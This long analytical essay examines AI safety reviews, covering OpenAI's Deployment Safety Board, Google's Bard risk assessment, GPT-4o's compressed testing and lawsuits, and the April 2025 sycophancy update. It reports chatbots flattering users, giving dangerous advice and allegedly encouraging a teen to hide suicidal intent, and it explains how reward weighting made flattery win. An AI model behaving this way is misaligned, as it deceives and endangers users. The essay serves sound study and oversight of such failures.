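Campbell did not think the model itself was a huge risk, but she argued that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with processes that people reliably followed. Her argument resembles Vaughan's about the space shuttle, but one skipped review is far from a normalization of deviance, and an executive refused to skip another review a year later.

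### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

That executive was Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth.

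Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel. "What Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing," she testified. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

Peters does not name the model, but other accounts identify it as GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. One of them, *Sam Altman firing drama detailed in new book excerpt*, is another summary of Hagey's account and reports that OpenAI's top lawyer denied having cleared the model. McCauley agreed that Altman's claim about the legal department was among the reasons for his firing, and added that the directors had seen "screenshots to that effect".

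The screenshots probably came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he recalls that D'Angelo, or D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley together, asked him to collect screenshots supporting what he had been telling them about Altman. He produced a 52-page memo, to which Murati reportedly contributed. A message in which Altman claimed to have legal clearance would be strong evidence that he made the claim but much weaker evidence that he was lying, because he could have misunderstood Kwon or turned a cautious answer into a firm one. McCauley's testimony and Hagey's book are not necessarily independent of Murati's account, since much of their content may have come from her.

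The legal department's involvement is odd, because Microsoft says that whether a model needs review depends on what it can do, which is a technical question. Perhaps the lawyers were interpreting the agreement between the two companies. People could also reasonably disagree about whether a new version of a model the DSB had already reviewed needed a second review. Altman could therefore have been right that GPT-4 Turbo did not need one, but wrong to say that the lawyers had decided this.

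According to Murati, nobody bypassed the DSB in the end. She made the practical decision to submit the model, whoever had the formal authority to grant an exemption. Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, contended in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, reports that Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, to assume this was true. Schizer answered that a board of directors cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. That principle is sound, and a false statement about whether a model needs a review would be enough for it to apply. But Molo's claim conflicts with Murati's sworn account that she sent the model for review, and her account is the better evidence.

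None of these accounts describes harm from GPT-4 Turbo, and in one small respect it was safer than its predecessors. Labenz had a prompt that got every earlier version of GPT-4 to carry out spear-phishing, in which a fraudster tricks a chosen victim with tailored messages. GPT-4 Turbo refused that prompt, though a subtler one still worked.

The safeguard worked because Murati did not rely on the word of Altman, the chief executive. She was senior enough to question the general counsel and insist on a review. A product manager told by Altman that the lawyers had cleared a model would probably have gone ahead, and might never have learned that they disagreed.

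### How Murati, Altman and OpenAI have explained themselves

Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", and did not present her evidence as a warning about dangerous models. She said she had wanted him to lead clearly without undermining her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her concern that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite. She still wanted him to remain chief executive, and pressed the directors for a fuller justification for firing him. In *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), a reporter at the trial describes a very long pause before Murati answered "not always" when asked whether she had found Altman candid by autumn 2023.

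This restraint makes her more believable on GPT-4 Turbo, since someone who wanted Altman to keep his job had little reason to invent a story that helped get him fired. Her account still calls for caution, because she now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, and *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) found that the documents shown at the trial mostly made her own account of the firing less clear.

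Her description also suggests a less sinister reading of the disputes, in which Altman did not want to release an unsafe model. If he tended to tell people what they wanted to hear, as Murati also testified, he might have told a busy technology chief that she could skip a review and told worried directors that the reviewers were satisfied. The safety process would be weaker either way, because the people who run it need to know which models have been through it.

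Musk's lawyers confronted Altman with the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner in May 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He said he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). This general denial leaves open what he believed the DSB had approved in winter 2022, when he heard about the test in India, and what Kwon had told him. When The Verge asked why he thought the directors had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for them. Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern, which included his resistance to the directors' oversight.

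OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on Toner's 2024 interview, and it has dismissed Musk's lawsuit as sour grapes. At the trial, its lawyers got Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI. That comparison had no bearing on whether Microsoft should have waited for the DSB before using GPT-4 in India.

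OpenAI also hired an outside firm to investigate the events around the firing, and the investigation had closed by May 2024. Zilis testified that her greatest concern was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. She is hardly neutral, as she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Her complaint is still reasonable, because investigators working for OpenAI were much better placed than a jury to compare the DSB's files with what Altman had told the directors.

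## Google's Bard: a risk review that did not stop the release

Google reviewed the Bard chatbot's risks before its public release on 21 March 2023, whereas Microsoft reportedly skipped such a review for GPT-4 in India. Two of Google's reviewers recommended against the release. Their director, Jen Gennai, changed their document and sent it to senior executives, who approved the launch. People familiar with the events told reporters that she had weakened the warning. Gennai says she corrected mistakes and added risks the reviewers had missed.

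Most of the evidence comes from two news investigations published in April 2023. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article republished by Communications Today, draws on accounts from 15 current and former employees of the two companies and on internal documents. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg article republished by Insurance Journal, draws on accounts from 18 current and former Google workers and on documents Bloomberg saw. Some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets, so the second article does not necessarily confirm the first independently.

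### From caution to "code red"

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020, well before ChatGPT, but considered it too risky to release to the public, according to three people who knew about the decision. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pushed for a public demonstration of their chatbot and that executives repeatedly turned them down, at least once saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both researchers left in 2021.

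At Google's antitrust trial in October 2023, the US Justice Department argued that the company had held back generative AI to protect its search monopoly, and that its quick response to Microsoft proved this, as Fortune (2023) reported. Google said it had been slow because the technology was dangerous. The department had a reason to prefer its own explanation, because it needed to show harm to consumers. Either way, Google already had the technology. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, a language model that Google had unveiled two years earlier.

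OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than two weeks later, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met to discuss the company's AI plans. Chief executive Sundar Pichai declared a "code red", and Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023, according to a New York Times article republished by Deccan Herald.

Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, told the council that Pichai was pushing hard for a release. Gennai attended and later described the meeting to her staff. In a recording that the Times reviewed, she relayed Walker's message as "This is the company priority", followed by "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." The recording is only second-hand evidence of what Walker said. Gennai also told her staff that some executives had insisted on keeping their safety standards. Her reviewers therefore knew what management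 wanted months before they submitted their assessment of Bard.

Pichai (2023) announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* on 6 February, the day before Microsoft opened its Bing preview. He said trusted testers would try it first and the public would get it "in the coming weeks". Bard then made a factual error in its demonstration. A Google employee told Fortune (2023) that the company had sped up its AI projects and was "trying to respond super quickly".

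Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, also argued for moving quickly. In an internal email in March, he wrote that the first company to release a product would win in the long run, and that a lead of a few weeks could be enough, Communications Today reports. If Google's leaders thought the same, they would have seen another month of review as a serious competitive risk.

### What staff found when they tried Bard

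Pichai asked the whole company to help test the chatbot, and Business Today (2023) reports that 80,000 employees did. In screenshots of an internal discussion, one employee called Bard "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". One wrote that Bard regularly answered questions about how to land a plane with advice that would end in a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death.

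In February an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

The screenshots are solid evidence that employees made these complaints before the release, but weaker evidence of how dangerous Bard was, because when 80,000 people test a chatbot, somebody will get an alarming answer from almost any model. The word "regularly" was one employee's impression. A count of wrong answers over a fixed set of questions about flying, diving and medicine would be much more useful, but Google has not published one. Some employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

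Google's leaders knew that Bard made things up. Prakash (2023) reported that Pichai warned staff in a launch-day memo that "things will go wrong". In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) told the public that Bard could present false information confidently, and gave the example of a houseplant whose scientific name it had got wrong. The example was honest but very mild, given that staff had reported Bard giving advice that could kill someone.

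### The reviewers' document

Gennai led Responsible Innovation, the group that checked whether products followed Google's published AI principles. Before Bard's review, the group had recorded concerns that chatbots could produce false information, harm users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people carry out mass harassment online.

In March two of Gennai's reviewers submitted their risk evaluation of Bard. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that the reviewers recommended blocking the release because they thought Bard was not ready, even with its safeguards. The same people said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said that she "overruled" the evaluation.

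In response, Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to give a view on whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had sent the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch".

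If that is right, "overruled" is the wrong word, because the senior leaders had the authority to decide and Gennai controlled what they read. Neither article names the leaders, and it is unclear whether they also sat on the review council.

Much of both accounts could be true. Gennai could have added five risks to the list and still described the most serious one in milder terms. In her published replies, she explains why she thinks the recommendation should not have been included, and she does not deny removing it.

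A third account appeared after Google's trouble with its Gemini image generator in February 2024. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former high-level employee said that the reviewers had called Bard unsafe and that Gennai had edited their responses. Some employees wanted to examine the data behind "concerning" early results, the person said, but were refused because Google was losing to ChatGPT. Google replied that these were old claims reflecting "a single former employee's view". The Times had cited two people for the central claim a year earlier, though the former employee may have been one of them.

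### What the word "experiment" changed

Google called Bard an experiment in its announcement, in its launch post and in a notice to users. Employees told Bloomberg that the company's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's shortcomings if it was called an experiment.

According to Gennai, reviewers of an experiment list its risks and leave the release decision to others. Fox Business reported that she also defended her decision by saying that Bard was a preview and that the usual review steps did not typically apply to demonstrations. The former employee rejected this defence in crude terms. It matters a good deal whether Google had written the rule down before March 2023, because two of Gennai's own reviewers apparently did not know about it or did not accept it.

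Two employees told Bloomberg that Google's ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud and sensitive subjects such as biometrics or children. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), however, reports that the company reviewed all its generative AI projects and carried out more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as before. Both accounts may be accurate, because Google could have tightened the rules after April.

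Google was also lowering the standard for its products. It scored their readiness in several categories, and in December 2022 Gennai told her group that faster releases might require some compromises. Child safety still required a score of 100 per cent. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough, instead of 99. If the score is the share of tests a product passes, lowering the minimum score from 99 to 80 allows twenty times as many failures.

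Gennai was talking about product launches generally, but other evidence links lower standards to experimental products. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post article from May 2023, reports that Google had lowered its standards for releasing experimental AI tools to smaller groups. The slides that the Times saw in January had set a stricter goal for a planned search chatbot, making factual accuracy a priority. For other products, Google would try to curb misinformation and dangerous content rather than prevent them.

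According to Gennai's statement, senior leaders approved the release on condition that Google kept training the model, strengthened its guardrails and added disclaimers. Her reviewers, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had no veto.

There is a reasonable case for treating experiments differently. Microsoft argued for the Bing preview on the grounds that real users find faults that staff miss, and the same argument applies to Bard. Google's first release was also narrower than an ordinary product launch. People in the United States and Britain had to join a waiting list, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice-president, said the company would expand access according to their feedback (SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT*). Google also capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, as Microsoft had done with Bing a month earlier.

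But a disclaimer protects people from some faults much better than others. Google warned users that Bard "may display inaccurate information or offensive statements", as quoted by Search Engine Land. That warning helps someone who asks for the name of a houseplant, because they can quickly check the answer and lose little if it is wrong. But a diver who asks how fast to surface may not discover an error in time. For answers like that, the waiting list limits how many people could be hurt, and calling Bard an "experiment" adds no further protection.

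*An overview of Bard* (Manyika and Hsiao, 2023) still called Bard an "early experiment" in a version updated on 19 October, seven months after the release. A lighter review is easier to defend when it expires on a fixed date or at a fixed number of users, after which the company must justify the product again.

### Correction or dilution

Gennai may have been doing her job, since a director can edit her team's draft and reviewers make mistakes. The former employee who accused her also described a review system that would have produced many mistakes. Google assigned cases through an online form, with no alerts and usually no deadline, and many reviewers had no background in AI or any technical field. If the Bard evaluation contained errors, somebody had to correct them before executives relied on it. Gennai also referred the decision to executives when she could have tried to settle it herself,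 and they would already have known that chatbots invent facts.

The less favourable reading is that the executives received a milder warning than the reviewers had written. Gennai was under pressure to soften it. Walker had told the council to fast-track AI projects, and Gennai had already prepared her staff for compromises. Employees responsible for safety told Bloomberg they had instructions not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them.

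The criticism of Gennai for removing the recommendation is persuasive even if everything she said is true. The executives may well have known that Bard was unreliable, but that doesn't mean they knew that two people whose job was to assess it thought Google should not release it. Gennai could have left their recommendation in and added a paragraph explaining that it fell outside their remit and that she disagreed. The claim about severity is more serious but less certain, because it depends on unnamed people's description of a document that neither newspaper published.

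The evaluation the two reviewers submitted, the version the senior leaders received, and the record of edits between them would settle the matter. If the severity ratings fell without new evidence, Gennai weakened the warning, but if they stayed the same or rose and she corrected real errors, her account is largely right. Minutes of the leaders' meeting could also show whether she told them about the reviewers' objection in person.

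Even an unedited document might not have stopped the launch. Pichai had announced Bard publicly and wanted it released, and the leaders could have read the recommendation and approved the release anyway, though they would then have been responsible for that decision. They might also have asked for a smaller change than a delay, such as having Bard refuse questions about flying or diving until it answered them safely.

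Google's next well-known failure, Gemini's image generator, is weak evidence that the company kept accepting the same fault. In February 2024 Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people in its pictures but had not allowed for cases where this was plainly wrong. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned. The former employee blamed a culture in which staff won promotion by launching products. That may be true, but the employee did not describe anyone warning about the image generator before its release.

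## Fixed dates and shortened testing: GPT-4o in May 2024

Unlike Google's reviewers, who finished assessing Bard before executives approved it, OpenAI's safety staff complained in spring 2024 that they had too little time to assess GPT-4o properly. They had not found a dangerous fault but worried that they might miss one. OpenAI launched the model, which works with text, images and sound, on 13 May, after about a week of final tests for catastrophic risks.

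### The week before the launch

Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush through a new testing protocol to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The Post first reported this in July 2024, in an article republished by the Sun Journal. The protocol came from the original Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was its first big trial. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three people complained that the company had "planned the launch after-party" before it knew whether the model was safe.

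The reply from OpenAI's side is better evidence than the party, which proves little because the company could have cancelled it. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took place in a single week. He thought this was long enough but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. Both sides therefore agree on how long the tests took but not on whether that was enough. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff, and that the company would allow more time in future.

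The representative also said that the team had done a lot to prepare. In April he saw that time would be short and agreed on a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the launch date would leave little time to study the results.

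*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) gives a harsher account, based on interviews with unnamed current and former employees and others who knew the company. One source said the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Murati for more time, but she said the date could not change. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, and the previous autumn she had insisted on sending GPT-4 Turbo to the Deployment Safety Board.

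According to the sources, OpenAI scheduled its event for 13 May to draw attention away from Google, which was due to present new AI features at its I/O conference the next day. OpenAI denies this and says that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. That claim is hard to reconcile with the account of its own preparedness representative, whose team had to fit its work to the launch date.

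OpenAI began testing GPT‑4o before the final week. Its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August, describes more than 100 outside red teamers who worked on successive versions from early March to late June. Much of their work concerned speech, which OpenAI held back in May. Staff also ran evaluations under the Preparedness Framework during training and a final sweep before the launch. The evaluations covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own.

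The published results were mostly reassuring. GPT-4o solved 19 per cent of high-school-level hacking challenges, none at college level and 1 per cent at professional level. In 100 attempts, it never completed a test of whether it could set up a working copy of itself. Employees had expected it to pass. But according to Kahn and colleagues' source, OpenAI had not finished or verified its safety testing by the launch, and relied on a preliminary assessment that the model was safe. Two outside evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, examined GPT-4o only after the text version was public, so their findings could not have affected the decision to release it.

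### The persuasion result

Under the framework, OpenAI rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if every rating was medium or below with safeguards in place. It rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium.

Kahn and colleagues report that after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion and told coworkers that the risk might be high. If OpenAI had confirmed a high rating before 13 May, its own rule would have required it to reduce the risk before releasing the model. The company replied that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and that the medium rating was correct.

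According to the system card, OpenAI tested persuasion by having participants read articles written by GPT-4o or talk with it about political topics, then comparing its effect on their opinions with that of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human writing in three of twelve comparisons, which put its persuasion risk just above the line between low and medium. The voice version's risk was rated low. Its conversations shifted opinions 65 per cent as much as conversations with another person did.

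These figures don't suggest a dangerously persuasive model, and the researcher may well have been wrong. But the card's persuasion results omit the disputed scores and don't explain the flaw, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's answer. The company also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. That is weak evidence about persuasion, because people who come to believe something false after talking to a chatbot are unlikely to report a problem.

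OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by the framework in April 2025. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the downgrade was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Another safety researcher, outside OpenAI, thought the company could reasonably handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service, since the risk is hard to evaluate before release. He was right that it is hard to evaluate, but that is a reason to allow more time for testing, and under the revised framework a bad result on persuasion no longer blocks a launch.

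### From months to days

Held promised more time in July 2024, and OpenAI released its next major model, o1, on 12 September. One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said that some staff thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough, but that Sam Altman wanted a quick release to impress investors and management overruled the objections. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who served on the board committee overseeing safety, replied that OpenAI had evaluated o1 rigorously and delivered it safely.

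The following April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days (relayed in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, but people testing o3, a newer model, had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that a current tester called this "reckless".

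Comparing six months of testing for GPT-4 with "days" for a later model probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI's red team worked on GPT-4 for six months, starting with early versions, while "days" seems to refer to the time testers had with one version of the later model. GPT-4o's testing could be described either way. Red teamers had about ten weeks with its successive versions before the May launch, still much less than six months, and the preparedness team had one week for its final evaluations.

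The Financial Times's more specific criticisms are harder to dismiss. In The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee objects to testing "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that OpenAI continues to develop. OpenAI said these were almost identical to the models it released. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had carried out its most demanding misuse tests only on older models. In these tests, staff give a model extra training to find out how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o but gave no such results for o3-mini, a later model. OpenAI may therefore have tested GPT-4o more thoroughly for this risk than some later models, despite the rush to release it.

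OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation helps with tests that a computer can score, but less with work that depends on people, such as red teaming. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the Financial Times report, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. A former employee told the newsletter that even inside OpenAI, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

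OpenAI's claim that GPT-4o's safe use gave it "confidence in its risk assessment" resembles the reasoning that Vaughan found at NASA, and the reports of rushed testing for o1 and o3 add to the resemblance. But OpenAI's managers may have approved the shorter tests because they were in a hurry each time, rather than because earlier ones had turned out well.

### How a fixed date changes the decision

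A fixed launch date limits which tests evaluators can run. With a week left, they can run tests that a computer scores overnight, but they may have to leave out those that need volunteers, extra training or a follow-up. OpenAI's study of persuasion by voice surveyed over 3,800 people and questioned participants again a week later, so nobody could have completed it on a final model in seven days. OpenAI did not need that study in May because it was holding back the voice features, but a test of the text model with the same design would not have fitted either. If staff drop such a test, executives may see only passing results and not realise that a test is missing.

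The results that do come in arrive late, when executives have much more to lose by stopping the launch. A failed test a month before the launch takes up some engineers' time. The same result, with the same danger to users, may mean cancelling everything if it comes three days before, when the company has announced an event and prepared its demonstrations.

Staff who want to release a model normally have to show that it is safe, but once a date is set, the launch will go ahead unless somebody can prove that the model is dangerous, and doubtful results no longer count against it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on the basis of a preliminary finding that it was safe, which staff had not verified. When the researcher later reported a high persuasion score, OpenAI examined the method and rejected the result. The company may have been right about the score, but the unfinished test that came out well deserved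 the same scrutiny.

Finally, managers who can't move the launch date plan to deal with a fault afterward. They may add a filter, watch for complaints or correct the model in the next update. This can be sensible if the fault is mild, but it exposes users to a serious fault while the company works on the repair.

The schedule below is invented, but it uses GPT-4o's launch date and the nine days reported by Kahn and colleagues. It assumes that the tests take six days, a repair takes four, and the Safety Advisory Group needs two days to review the new results.

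| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| 4–9 May | Staff test the final model |
| 10 May | Staff learn that the model has failed one test and begin a repair |
| 13 May | Planned launch; engineers finish the repair that evening |
| 14 May | Google's conference |
| 14–19 May | Staff repeat all the tests, because the repair may have changed other behaviour |
| 20–21 May | The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results |
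| 22 May | Earliest launch of the repaired model |

On 10 May the company has twelve days of work left and three days to do it. The repair alone would take more than three days, so skipping the retest would not be enough to meet the date. If the company insists on 13 May, it must release the model with the fault or release something else.

OpenAI's fallback plan was a good answer to this problem, because with an older, tested version ready, executives could have rejected the new one and still held their event. But the representative did not say how bad a result had to be to count as "alarming", and a borderline score could easily have led to an argument just before the launch. The plan also could not help with a result that arrived after 13 May, as the disputed persuasion score did.

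### The case for deadlines

Deadlines force people to decide. Without one, a company may keep testing for months because researchers can always think of another test and nobody wants to take responsibility for stopping. A deadline also helps testers plan. OpenAI's team could book evaluators in several cities because it knew roughly when the model would arrive.

More testing also brings diminishing returns. If a team finds a fifth of the remaining faults each day, it will have found 79 per cent after one week, 96 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. The third week adds very little and delays the release of a useful product. GPT-4o was also a fairly safe candidate for a short test, because it only matched GPT-4 Turbo, which was already on sale, in English text and coding.

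That calculation does not account for some faults being harder to find than others. Testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into its testing, according to Windows Central's account of the Financial Times report. An earlier Financial Times article (2023) describes a red teamer who used GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. OpenAI had time to block such answers before the wider release. A one-week test might have missed the problem or left no time to fix it.

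Other faults may take longer to appear than any company would wait to release a product. Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft told Axios in 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He was right about problems that develop over months of conversation. For those problems, watching for harm after release and acting on it matters more than a few more weeks of testing.

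A company can get most of the benefits of a deadline by setting a date for the launch decision and announcing the launch only after deciding. It can also start outside tests earlier. OpenAI has since described giving independent evaluators early checkpoints, including some with fewer safeguards, though this works only if the checkpoints closely resemble the final model. Companies can also change their schedules. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards.

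### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, by suicide that April. It was the first lawsuit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents allege that GPT-4o became Adam's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to hide his intentions from his family.

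The Raines also blame the way OpenAI launched the model. In their complaint, they accuse Altman of speeding up the release while "deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols", and accuse employees whose names they did not know when they filed of overriding recommendations to delay it. These accusations go further than the press reports, in which safety staff asked for more time and Murati refused, but a complaint sets out only what the plaintiffs hope to prove. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI and Altman had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

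In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of service. According to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the family's lawyer complained that OpenAI had not addressed the claim of a rushed launch. If OpenAI persuades a jury that ChatGPT did not cause the death, it could win even if the jury thinks the launch was rushed.

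The dates make the link between the short tests and Adam's death less direct. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, four months after the launch, and first mentioned suicide to it in December. OpenAI was updating GPT-4o during this period, so he was probably not using exactly the model that staff had tested in May. The sycophantic update of 25 April 2025 could not have played any part, because Adam had died on 11 April.

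It is also doubtful that more testing time in May 2024 would have protected him. None of the framework's four categories covered how the model would treat a distressed teenager over several months, so a longer round of the same tests would probably have missed the danger. In early testing, OpenAI did notice that some users seemed to be forming a bond with the model. One told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote in the system card that these cases appeared harmless but needed further study, and did not say whether staff saw them before the May launch. The Raines' criticism of the model's design and safeguards therefore seems stronger than their criticism of the schedule, unless they can show that OpenAI dropped a relevant test to save time.

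Other families have made similar claims. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, says OpenAI rushed GPT-4o past meaningful safety testing before the death of Amaurie Lacey, and makes the same allegation in a lawsuit over the death of Joshua Enneking. On 3 February 2026, California's courts joined the Lacey case with similar ones in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco.

Two more lawsuits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself on 5 August 2025. According to the Daily Journal, the complaints allege that he had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o over several months and that it reinforced his paranoid beliefs. He could have used the sycophantic version during the few days it was available, depending on when those conversations began. One of the complaints also alleges that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite known safety risks, according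 to the law firm Benesch's newsletter, *AI Reporter* (2026).

In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed the case brought for Soelberg's estate to continue. He found that the related state case was not similar enough to replace it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). Neither his ruling nor the joining of the California cases tested the allegations about May 2024. If the lawsuits reach discovery on those allegations, OpenAI may have to hand over the safety teams' messages to Murati, which are publicly known only through unnamed sources.

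## The April 2025 GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with almost anything they told it, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI admits that some of its expert testers had doubts about the new version and that it considered holding the update back because of them, but went ahead because users in an A/B test liked it. A later New York Times investigation suggests that the testers' warning was clearer than OpenAI had made it sound, and that the company was also looking at how often people came back to ChatGPT. Nobody has blamed a shortage of testing time, as staff did for GPT-4o's original launch.

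### How training made ChatGPT more agreeable

OpenAI combined several improvements in the update, including better use of user feedback, changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. A week after the launch, the company's "early assessment" was that each may have helped make the combined model sycophantic.

OpenAI gave the most detail about one change in the update, which turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into an additional reward signal. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

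OpenAI has not published the weights it gave these signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how the weights can change which answer wins. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter him. The primary signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, although the primary signal's scores are the same. Two changes that each moved the model halfway to the point where flattery wins would look harmless in separate tests but cause trouble together.

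In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) makes an educated guess about what caused the sycophancy. A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. Lambert thinks OpenAI trained a separate model to predict clicks on single answers, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise, so ChatGPT could keep raising its score without giving better answers. He also relays a remark by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. Thumbs-up data has this weakness because users rate the answers to their own prompts.

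OpenAI found that users' stored memories sometimes increased the flattery, although it had no evidence that they did so broadly. A tester with a new account would miss such cases, and as Lambert points out, no company can invent enough test users to cover everyone's history.

The thumbs signal was probably only part of the cause. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, from February 2026, cites a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the users' choices. OpenAI therefore had more than one way of training the model on what users liked. Altman soon conceded that the April update was not the only sycophantic one.

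### What the review found

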